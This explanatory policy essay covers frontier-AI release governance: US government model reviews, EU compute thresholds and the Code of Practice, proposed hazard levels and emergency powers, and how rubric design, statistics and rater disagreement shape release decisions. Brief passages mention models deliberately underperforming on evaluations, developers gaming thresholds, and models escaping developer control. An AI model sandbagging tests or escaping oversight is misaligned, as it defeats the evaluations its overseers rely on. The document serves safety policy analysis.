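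OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity, but that rating did not cause the delay, since the company had been ready to release them widely with its own safeguards. There is also no public sign that the government had designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model, and the agencies still had more than a month to set the threshold when the preview began. The case therefore shows how much influence the government had over a release, but not how the threshold works.

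The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The government had restricted Fable 5 two weeks before OpenAI's preview, so any company that received a request knew what might happen if it refused. That is plausible, but the public record doesn't show that officials threatened OpenAI, and a company might also agree to a short delay because it took the security concern seriously. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to define that power and require disclosure and court review of its use.

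De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes the lack of timing rules for reviews. In the GPT-5.6 case, outsiders could not tell when the review period started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. She proposes a maximum period after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Without such a default, a review could become an indefinite ban even if officials never decided to impose one.

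### Should the threshold be secret?

Critics of the secrecy mostly accept that some of the tests should be classified. De Mooy uses export control as her model. The United States has long published thresholds for sensitive technology, such as encryption key length and computing hardware performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests a similar public screen for AI, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The government would then use its classified tests to decide.

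Suppose the public screen were a score of 60% on an open set of hacking tasks. The developer of a model that scored 45% could plan its release without waiting for the NSA. The developer of a model that scored 70% would expect a review, but the NSA might still find the model poor at the attacks it worried about and decide not to designate the model. The screen would be an alert threshold, so it could be fairly crude as long as the government set it low enough. An adversary who knew the 60% figure would learn little about the contents of the classified tests.

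A developer could avoid such a screen by making little effort to elicit a model's best performance, keeping its score just below the line. De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before training finishes, whether they will face a review. A capability score can't fully allow this because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The government might therefore need both compute as an early indication and a capability score as the later screen.

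The case for secrecy rests partly on intelligence. Tech Policy Press explains that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Semafor's columnist adds that early access gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. These are good reasons to hide test questions and results, but weaker reasons to hide which kinds of capability lead to a review, how long a review may last, or how many models the government has reviewed.

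Semafor's columnist also argues that the science is too young for there to be much to hide. He compares AI with aviation in the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of advances in technology and regulation. If he is right, any threshold published now would probably be poor, and developers might treat it as more meaningful than it was. But aviation became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes, and outside researchers can't correct a bad threshold they have never seen. The columnist concedes that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence.

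Secrecy also affects competition, because companies that have read the framework can plan their launches around it while smaller developers have to guess. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had been approved for early access as of August and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She recommends giving developers a written explanation of each decision and a right of appeal to another authority, and publishing annual statistics on reviews and their outcomes.

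### Federal testing since October

Since October, the US government has become less open about its testing. The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and was informally reporting to a White House office. In August, Congress had already questioned the centre's silence on test results, although the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

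The administration has also made progress on a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways, so they concern models' behavior rather than the capabilities covered by the order's threshold.

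### The European Union's compute line

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. In a template for company frameworks, METR (2025) describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It lists four main categories: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

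The law presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (weights) on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is about 1.02 × 10^25, and the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

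*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts the European figure with the 10^26 operations at which the Biden administration's 2023 order required developers to report. The same 100-billion-parameter model would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach that higher figure. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but De Mooy notes that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act uses the same number.

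De Mooy also points out that developers can plan a training run to stay just below a compute threshold, and that fine-tuning can add dangerous skills with little compute. The EU counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold simply by moving much of the training to a later stage. But a small amount of fine-tuning could still make a model much better at hacking without taking it over the threshold.

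The Commission can deal with some of these cases by designating a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
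- benchmark results, and how autonomous, adaptable and well equipped with tools the model is;
- its reach in the EU's market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered EU businesses have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex doesn't assign weights to these criteria, so the Commission has to judge the whole record. Some criteria concern how widely a model is used, so a moderately capable model used by thousands of businesses could qualify in Europe. Usage has no stated role in the American designation. The American approach is better suited to a small model with unusual hacking skills, if its developer submits it voluntarily, because the benchmark tests those skills directly. A specialised biology model could fall outside both systems, since the American test covers only cyber capability and the European rules apply only to general-purpose models.

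### Risk tiers and reference models

The compute threshold determines which developers have extra duties, but not whether a particular model is safe enough to release. To judge that, most developers use the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act.

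Under the Code, a developer defines "systemic risk tiers" for each main risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also take account of estimates of harm or the model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability, and the chance that someone bypasses the safeguards.

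The Code lets each company define its own tiers, so two developers can draw them in different places. METR (2025) bases a later version of its template mainly on the Code and includes a section on risk tiers, but warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code. The Code's requirement for a tier that has not yet been reached could be awkward for OpenAI, because GPT-6 Astra is already at Critical, the company's top cyber level. OpenAI would seem to need to add a tier above Critical in its European documents or divide Critical into parts.

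The Code is more lenient with a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know enough about it to make a proper comparison, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, and the new model must meet three conditions:

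- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, for example in design, tools or safeguards, is likely to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for a particular risk does not need independent outside evaluation for that risk before release. The table applies the benchmark condition to two invented models, with a 2-point margin of error.

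| Cyber benchmark | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 62% | 58% | 50% |
| Writing exploits | 40% | 41% | 49% |
| Attacking a test network | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| Average | 52.3% | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Meets the benchmark condition? | – | Yes | No |

Model B has the lowest average but fails because it is 9 points better than the reference at writing exploits. Model A is 1 point above the reference on the same test, which is within the margin.

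Model A could still fail the other conditions. If Model A could run code on its own and the reference could only answer questions, Model A might carry out attacks that the reference could only describe, even if both had the same knowledge. Model A might also qualify for cyberattack but not for biological weapons, in which case its developer would still need outside evaluators for biology.

This is a formal version of the relative capability assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes, and it likewise doesn't work for a new frontier model that outperforms every reference model. The margin of error could also let small gains add up. If each of ten successive models scored 1 point higher than the last and served as the reference for the next, the tenth would score 10 points above the original without any model failing a comparison. Developers can avoid this by always comparing new models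 with the last one that had a full outside evaluation.

### Hazard levels with set safeguards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy proposal from November 2026, objects that American companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have the government define a common scale of hazard levels, each with required safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy's laboratories would develop the levels with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

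Independent federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to models and facilities and check during development whether safeguards matched each model's risk. Their authority would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions. This would fix two weaknesses of the present system, in which companies write their own bands and are the only ones to judge whether a model has reached them.

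The scale is modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These models are hard to apply to AI. The Department of Energy categorises a nuclear facility by dividing the amount of each radioactive material by a threshold quantity and adding up the fractions. A facility with 60% of the threshold quantity of one material and 50% of another totals 1.1, so it reaches the category. Nobody knows how to add 60% of a dangerous cyber capability to 50% of a dangerous biological one, or whether the sum would mean anything.

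Biosafety levels are a closer match, since experts assign them by judging how infectious a pathogen is, how severe the disease is, and whether a treatment exists. These properties usually change slowly, while a model can become more dangerous when its developer adds tools or improves its training. The agencies would need to revise the AI levels often, and six months is a short time to write even the first version. The proposal also does not specify what an examiner could do if a company released a model without the required safeguards. It describes civil liability and penalties mainly for companies that conceal or recklessly ignore risks in military and intelligence systems.

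### An emergency power based on harm

A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers in October would limit the government's power to block a model's release. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relies on Politico's account, the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

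Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess AI companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could stop a model by itself. The department restricted Fable 5 without going to court first, and the draft would probably prevent it from shutting down a model that way again.

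The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that reporters considered the figures high and that a company subject to the law wrote it. Anthropic called the policies sensible. The figures are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the word "imminent" is likely to be a greater obstacle than the figures.

Suppose Model X has a 1% chance over the next year of helping someone kill 10,000 people, while Model Y has a 90% chance of causing 30 deaths next week through attacks on hospitals. Expected deaths are 100 for X and 27 for Y, so only X would exceed a limit of 50 expected deaths. Under the draft, a judge might refuse to suspend either model. The danger from X isn't clearly imminent, and the danger from Y is too small unless the attacks would also severely injure enough people or cost more than $1 billion. The press accounts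 give no minimum probability, so the outcome would depend largely on how judges interpret "imminent".

The two proposals would treat a model like GPT-6 Astra very differently. Under the hazard-level proposal, its hacking ability would probably place it high on the scale, and OpenAI would need the prescribed safeguards even if nobody was planning an attack. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was near, which would be difficult while OpenAI's classifiers and access limits were working. But the draft includes a way to stop a model in an emergency, which the hazard-level proposal doesn't describe. Congress could combine them, using hazard levels for ordinary releases and the court procedure for emergencies.

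Anthropic has also called for routine requirements. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that developers publish summaries of their tests in four risk categories and a risk report at least every six months. In November, Amodei went further and included embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI in his principles for legislation. The evaluators resemble the examiners in the hazard-level proposal.

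Another bill, the House FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft combines a similar power with a legal duty of care for AI companies. The Senate draft and Anthropic's would both override some state AI laws. Democrats have mostly resisted such overrides, and they won majorities in both chambers in November, so any bill that includes one will be harder to pass from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may act faster than Congress.

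## How the design of a rubric changes the decision

A government that set common hazard levels would still need a way to turn a model's test results into a level. Companies have the same problem when they write a rubric, a set of rules for scoring results and converting the scores into a decision. Two sensible rubrics can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

### One model under six rules

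In this hypothetical example, testers score a model from 0 to 4 in four domains, with 4 the most dangerous. The model gets 1 for biology, 4 for cyber, 2 for autonomy and 1 for AI research. Its developer releases models normally if the overall result is below 2.5, uses a staged rollout from 2.5 up to 3.5, and limits access to vetted users at 3.5 or above.

| Combining rule | Calculation | Result | Release |
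|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1 + 4 + 2 + 1) / 4 | 2.0 | Normal |
| Geometric mean | Fourth root of 1 × 4 × 2 × 1 | 1.7 | Normal |
| Weighted average, with half the weight on cyber | 4 × 1/2 + (1 + 2 + 1) × 1/6 | 2.7 | Staged |
| Highest score | Highest of 1, 4, 2, 1 | 4 | Vetted users only |
| Lowest score, so that every domain must be dangerous | Lowest of 1, 4, 2, 1 | 1 | Normal |
| Highest score, but cyber counts only if autonomy is at least 3 | Highest of 1, 2, 1 | 2 | Normal |

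OpenAI's 2023 scorecard and NVIDIA's model risk score both take the highest score as the overall result. Under OpenAI's current framework and the EU's Code of Practice, the model would have no overall result, and its cyber score would lead to cyber safeguards whatever its other scores were. This removes the need to combine scores across domains, but someone still has to combine many cyber tests into one cyber rating, and could use the same rules to do it.

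The average does not show the model's unusual strength, because a model that scored 2 in every domain would also average 2.0. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates this problem in country rankings with an example in which one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, but the geometric mean penalises the uneven country, giving it 2.14 while the other still gets 6.

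The geometric mean has the wrong effect on danger scores because it penalises unevenness. In a country index, where high scores are good, this draws attention to neglected problems. But a lower danger score means a safer model, so the specialised hacking model (1.7) looks safer than the model with 2 in every domain (2.0). If the hacking model scored 0 in biology, its geometric mean would be 0, however high its hacking score.

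A developer that wants to count peaks more heavily without relying entirely on the highest score can use a power mean:

result = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. The example model's score is 2.3 with p = 2 and 2.9 with p = 4, and it approaches 4 as p increases. The value of p determines how far weakness in one domain can offset strength in another.

### When one score can offset another

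Letting high scores offset low ones makes sense when several tests measure the same ability. If a model does well on one set of exploit-writing tasks and badly on a similar set, its true ability is probably somewhere in between, and averaging the two scores reduces the error.

Letting a low score in one domain offset a high score in another seldom makes sense. If a criminal can use a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital is no safer because the model is bad at biology. A developer can reasonably add up expected harm across domains, as Anterola and colleagues do, but in that sum, weakness in biology means only that biology adds little harm, not that the harm from cyberattacks is any smaller.

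Adding scores also assumes that the domains don't interact. The OECD gives a counterexample from air pollution, where four acidifying substances together damage plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Hacking skill and autonomy may combine in a similar way. If a skilled model needs instructions at every step, its users can carry out only as many attacks as they have time to supervise, but they can run far more if it works alone. Yet an extra point of autonomy raises an average by the same amount whether the model is an expert hacker or can't hack at all.

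Requiring a high score on every test is justified when the tests cover successive steps in one attack and the attacker has no other way to complete a missing step. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's guide to prioritising software flaws (CISA, 2022) uses this kind of rule. It classes a flaw as automatable only if attackers can reliably automate all four steps of reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery and exploitation. For harm to the public, by contrast, one serious kind of harm, such as physical injury or the bankruptcy of several people, is enough to raise the rating.

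CISA also recognises that barriers can fail. A login requirement normally stops an attack from spreading automatically, but not if another common flaw gives the attacker an account. Similarly, a model's inability to do one step in making a weapon offers little protection if attackers can do that step themselves, hire someone who can, or use a different model. A developer whose rubric requires the model to succeed at every step therefore needs evidence that any step the model can't do is hard for attackers to complete by other means.

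### Adding ranks and choosing weights

Scores from 0 to 4 are usually ordinal, meaning they rank the levels without showing how far apart they are. Suppose experts later estimate that levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to 1, 3, 9 and 27 units of harm. The table compares the example model with Model Y, another invented model that is fairly dangerous in three domains.

| Model | Scores | Average score | Average estimated harm |
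|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 1, 4, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Model Y | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2.5 | 7 |

With the same ratings, Model Y is more dangerous by average score but less dangerous by estimated harm. Anyone who adds ordinal scores assumes, often without noticing, that the steps between levels are equal. The highest-score rule doesn't require that assumption, but it does require a 4 in cyber to be as bad as a 4 in biology, and whoever writes the definitions has to justify that.

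The OECD explains that a weight in a weighted sum works as an exchange rate between domains, but people tend to read it as a domain's importance. If cyber has a weight of one half and biology one sixth, three extra points in biology are worth one extra point in cyber. A committee that votes on how important cyber is may never have considered that trade-off. Equal weights also set an exchange rate, and they can disguise a lack of evidence for any particular choice of weights.

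Overlapping tests give extra weight to the skills they share, and splitting a benchmark in two has the same effect in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Correlation alone doesn't prove that two scores overlap. The OECD mentions two business indicators, using the internet and having a website, that have a correlation of 0.88, and it leaves open whether they measure the same thing. It is often hard to tell with AI models too, because a model that is strong in one domain is usually strong in others.

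The choice of weights can have large effects. The OECD ranked 23 countries on the same technology data using five weighting methods. Finland came first every time, but South Korea ranged from second to sixth and Norway from fifth to sixteenth. Norway's best rank came under the "benefit of the doubt" method, which gives each country the weights that maximize its score. A developer that chose its weights after seeing its model's results could likewise pick the ones that produce the most favorable score.

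Adding up ranks is no safer, because removing one candidate can reorder the others. In another of the OECD's examples, four countries are ranked on seven indicators and get points for their positions. Country a wins with 13 points, ahead of b with 12, c with 11 and d with 6. If d is removed, c wins and a comes last of the three. If a developer ranked models this way to find the most dangerous one, withdrawing an old, weak model could change the answer.

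The OECD recommends recalculating an index with other plausible weights and rules to see whether the result changes. For the example model, if every combination of weights is equally likely, about 19% raise the weighted average to 2.5 or more, and fewer than 1% raise it to 3.5. Under most weights, the model would therefore still get a normal release. This does not show that a weighted average is the right rule for the purpose, and the OECD likewise warns that a robust index is not necessarily a sensible one.

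### Chance near the cut-off

Suppose a developer restricts any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A model with a true success rate of 48% is just below the threshold, but in a test of 40 tasks it will solve 20 or more about 46% of the time. If the policy instead restricts only models that solve more than 50%, the model has to solve 21 tasks to be restricted, and the chance of that is 34%. With 400 tasks and the original rule, the model still reaches the threshold in about 23% of runs.

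A developer can repeat the test and report the result it wants. A model with a true rate of 52% falls below the line in 34% of runs with 40 tasks. If the developer runs the test three times and reports the lowest result, the model has a 71% chance of passing as safe. The policy should fix the number of runs, and which result counts, before testing starts.

A lower alert line reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model. If the developer investigates any model that solves at least 15 of the 40 tasks, it will miss a model with a true rate of 50% only about 4% of the time. But it will also investigate a model with a true rate of 30% about 19% of the time. Those extra investigations are reasonable if each one means a week of expert testing, but perhaps not if it means stopping development.

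Errors also build up across tests. If each of ten independent tests wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, at least one will flag it 40% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the developer would have to reduce each test's false alarm rate to about 0.5%, which usually makes the tests miss more dangerous models. Requiring every test to flag a model also makes it easier to miss a dangerous one. If five independent tests each detect a real capability 90% of the time, all five detect it only 59% of the time.

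The best rule is often between these extremes. The table shows the results for five tests of the same capability, each with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

| Tests that must flag the model | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Over 99.9% | 22.6% |
| At least 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| At least 3 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| At least 4 | 91.9% | Under 0.01% |
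| All 5 | 59.0% | Under 0.01% |

Requiring two or three tests to agree looks clearly better than requiring one or all five only because the calculation assumes the tests make independent mistakes. If testers use poor tools, or the model deliberately underperforms, all the tests may miss the danger at once. If that happens with 10% of dangerous models, no rule in the table could catch more than 90% of them.

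The tests also have to measure the same capability. Two out of five is a sensible requirement for five tests of exploit writing. If the tests covered five different weapons, the same requirement would clear a model that could help build only one of them.

### Who has to prove what

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the decision then depends on the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and a model solves 16 of 40 tasks, or 40%. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26% to 55%, so the true rate could be above or below the threshold.

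A developer that acts only on proof of danger would do nothing, because the result doesn't show that the model has reached 50%. A developer that acts unless danger is ruled out would add safeguards. At this confidence level, solving at least 27 tasks would show that the model is over the threshold, and solving no more than 13 would show that it is under. The two policies lead to opposite decisions for any result from 14 to 26. With 400 tasks, this range narrows to about 45% to 55%.

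Taking precautions when tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did for Astra and Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, rewards good testing. Small tests rarely produce clear enough results, so a developer that has to prove safety benefits from running a larger one. If critics had to prove danger instead, the developer would be better off with a small test.

The weakness of the phrase is that no test can rule out a capability completely. Without a stated standard, a cautious developer could apply it to almost any model, and a less cautious one could declare the danger ruled out after a few failed attempts. One way to set a standard is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. A developer should act when:

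probability that the model is dangerous > C / (C + L)

C is the loss from adding unnecessary safeguards, and L is the loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. If L is 19 times as large as C, the developer should add safeguards when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If L is 99 times as large, the threshold is 1%. Nobody can measure these losses precisely, but publishing even a rough ratio would show outsiders how cautious the developer intends to be.

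Under the formula, the same evidence can also justify one response and not another. Extra monitoring is a small burden compared with halting development, so a developer should start monitoring at a much lower probability than it would need to halt. A policy that ties both responses to the same "cannot rule out" judgement will tend to start monitoring too late or halt development too early.

CISA does not let its analysts answer "unknown" when they are uncertain. They have to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which, as CISA acknowledges, requires reliable historical evidence. This suits software flaws, since analysts have seen thousands of them. It would work badly for the first AI model to gain a dangerous ability, because analysts judging from past models would assume that the new one lacked it.

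### How far raters agree

Different people using a rubric should also give the same model roughly the same scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual system for rating software flaws, is a useful precedent because many organisations have used it for years. An analyst chooses values for eight metrics, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something, and a formula turns these into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and anything above that is Critical.

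Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each rate four common flaws or security weaknesses. They concentrated on metrics that experts had called troublesome, so their results probably exaggerate disagreement across the whole system. Users disagreed most about Scope, which records whether an attack affects resources beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. They split roughly 60 to 40 on each of the five flaws for which the study examined Scope. At that rate, two users picked at random would agree only 52% of the time.

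Many users were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same items again, and 68% changed the severity band of at least one. Depending on the item, between 34% and 56% of users changed their rating. The descriptions were the same, so these changes came from the raters.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well users scored vulnerabilities. Users who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them, so clear definitions help only if people look at them. Most participants still found CVSS useful, mainly as a common way to communicate severity.

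One participant admitted to choosing an arbitrary answer to force a low score. Formulas are generally open to this, because a rater who already has a result in mind can choose inputs that produce it.

Assuming equal distances between answers makes adding ordinal scores risky, and it also affects how reliable a rubric appears to be. Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that makes this assumption. For one flaw, about 60% of users chose one answer and nearly 30% chose the neighbouring one, which gave a coefficient of 0.75. For another, a 60–40 split between answers further apart gave only 0.21.

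Simple percentages can be even more misleading when most of the cases are harmless. Suppose a person and an AI model each grade 100 transcripts, and each marks 10 as dangerous. They give the same grade to 86 transcripts, which sounds good. But two graders who each picked 10 at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

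Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two graders agree on only three of the dangerous transcripts. A developer that uses models as graders, as Anthropic does for its R&D Automation Index, should therefore report agreement on the dangerous cases separately. It also needs to compare the model's grades with human grades, because a model that gives the same grade every time may be repeating the same mistake.

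### The trouble with risk matrices

Many industries rate risks with a matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The colour of each cell, usually green, yellow or red, determines the response. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that people praise these matrices particularly when there is little or no data, as is the case for most AI developers.

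In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%), partly because they put very different risks in the same cell. If the top severity category starts at a thousand deaths, an attack that kills 2,000 people gets the same severity rating as a pandemic that kills 20 million.

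A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. In this invented example, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | 0.140 | Green |
| Q | 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | 0.065 | Yellow |
| R | 0.60 (high) | 0.15 (low) | 0.090 | Yellow |

Risk P is the largest of the three, yet it is the only one rated green. The matrix therefore gets P's comparisons with Q and R both wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right on average. Cox shows that matrices can be "worse than useless" in this way when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his work, notes that this pattern is quite common. The pattern is also plausible for AI, since people use models for fraud far more often than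 they could use them to start a pandemic.

Designers often make risk matrices worse through their choice of colours. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) summarises a review that found inconsistent colouring in most of the papers it examined. For example, some red cells represented smaller risks than some yellow ones.

One of Cox's conditions for a sensible risk matrix is betweenness. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) explains it as the requirement that a small change in likelihood or impact should not move a risk straight from green to red. A rubric whose only outcomes are release and hold can't meet that requirement, because a small change can always move a model near the line across it. This is a good reason to have alert thresholds and staged rollouts even if the tests are accurate.

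For AI risks, a developer could write down its estimates of likelihood and harm as well as choosing a cell. The estimates would be very uncertain, but a range from 10 to 10,000 expected deaths would show readers how little the developer knows, which a yellow cell doesn't do.

### Decision trees that end in an action

*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) argues that a rating system should produce a decision rather than a number. It notes that CVSS scores are accurate only to within about half a point. Critical starts at 9.0, so a flaw that scores 8.9 is officially High, but the paper describes it as "really 60% high and 40% critical".

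Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a composite score. The analyst answers a few questions in words, and each combination of answers leads to an action. This avoids adding together ratings of different things, and anyone who disagrees with the result can find the answer that caused it.

SSVC can rank flaws very differently from CVSS because it uses different criteria, including physical safety, which the CVSS base score does not directly measure. For example, a flaw in Medtronic insulin pumps that could let an attacker trigger a dose of insulin had a CVSS score of 5.3 (Medium), while a flaw in a finance program scored 8.8 (High). Under SSVC, the pump flaw needed a fix outside the normal update schedule, but the finance flaw could wait for the next scheduled update.

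CISA's version of the tree has four outcomes, ranging from Track, where an organisation fixes the flaw on its normal schedule, to Act, where its leaders get involved and it fixes the flaw as soon as possible. The tree leads to Act only if there is reliable evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. That requirement makes sense for deciding which of many existing flaws to fix first, but in a rubric for releasing AI models it would rule out the strongest response until the harm had begun.

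Raters can still disagree when they use a decision tree. Spring and colleagues tested a draft of SSVC with six analysts, who each rated nine flaws, once as a supplier of the software and once as an organisation using it. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.81 on whether attackers were exploiting the flaw but only 0.12 on the flaw's effect on safety. On the recommended action, it was 0.23 in the supplier role and 0.30 in the user role. Five of the six analysts had written the system, so outsiders might have agreed even less. The team then clarified several definitions and replaced the question about the value of a supplier's product, but did not repeat the test.

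The analysts agreed most about things they could look up and least about consequences they had to imagine. Similarly, AI testers would probably agree on whether a model completed a simulated network attack without help, but they would be less likely to agree on whether that ability could cause severe harm. A rubric could use factual questions wherever possible and have several people answer questions about consequences independently before discussing them.

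CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to adapt the SSVC decision process but advises against changing its questions and definitions. AI developers could do something similar. If they all defined a cyber score of 4 the same way, they could still disagree about whether to release a model with that score, and outsiders could see that they disagreed about acceptable risk. The US government has moved towards decision trees for software flaws. According to Resilient Cyber, a CISA directive has replaced CVSS-based federal repair deadlines with SSVC.

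### The choices that matter most

The way testers elicit a model's capabilities can change the result more than any combining rule. Suppose the example model's cyber score is 1 if it solves 10–29% of the tasks and 4 if it solves at least 70%. It has a 12% chance of solving each task on a single attempt, so it scores 1. With ten independent attempts at each task, it solves 72% of them and scores 4. If testers allowed only one attempt, the model's scores would be 1, 1, 2 and 1, and it would qualify for normal release under all six rules in the first table. A rubric should therefore specify the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of expert effort, and these should match what a determined attacker could use.

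The baseline can have almost as much effect, as it does in the jailbreak scales. If the cyber score measured only what the model adds to existing tools, and a rival's public model already deserved a 3, the example model would score 1. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, keeps the score from falling as rivals improve, but it becomes less informative about a particular release over time. A developer could score each model against both a fixed baseline and a current one.

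Gates need particular care because later tests can't correct a mistake made there. In the first table, raising the autonomy score from 2 to 3 would make the cyber score count, which would move the model from normal release to vetted users only. If raters disagreed about autonomy as often as CVSS users disagreed about Scope, the decision would depend largely on who scored the model. A gate is safest when raters can check the answer and when a model that fails it can't cause the harm.

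The safety margin should reflect the errors the developer expects. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 50% on a test, and the developer allows 8 points for chance, 10 for weak elicitation and 6 for progress before the next assessment. The alert threshold would then be 26%. The developer adds the allowances because weak elicitation and later progress both make the measured score understate the danger, so they don't cancel each other out. Chance can raise or lower the score, and using more tasks would reduce the allowance for it.

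Someone will also need the power to override the rubric, since no rubric covers every case, and it matters whether that person can lower ratings or only raise them. If a rubric flags 90 of 100 dangerous models and wrongly clears the other 10, a reviewer who can only raise ratings, and who notices half the mistakes, reduces the number missed to 5. If the reviewer can also lower ratings and wrongly clears 10% of the flagged models, another 9 get through and the total rises to 14, which is more than the 10 missed with no reviewer.

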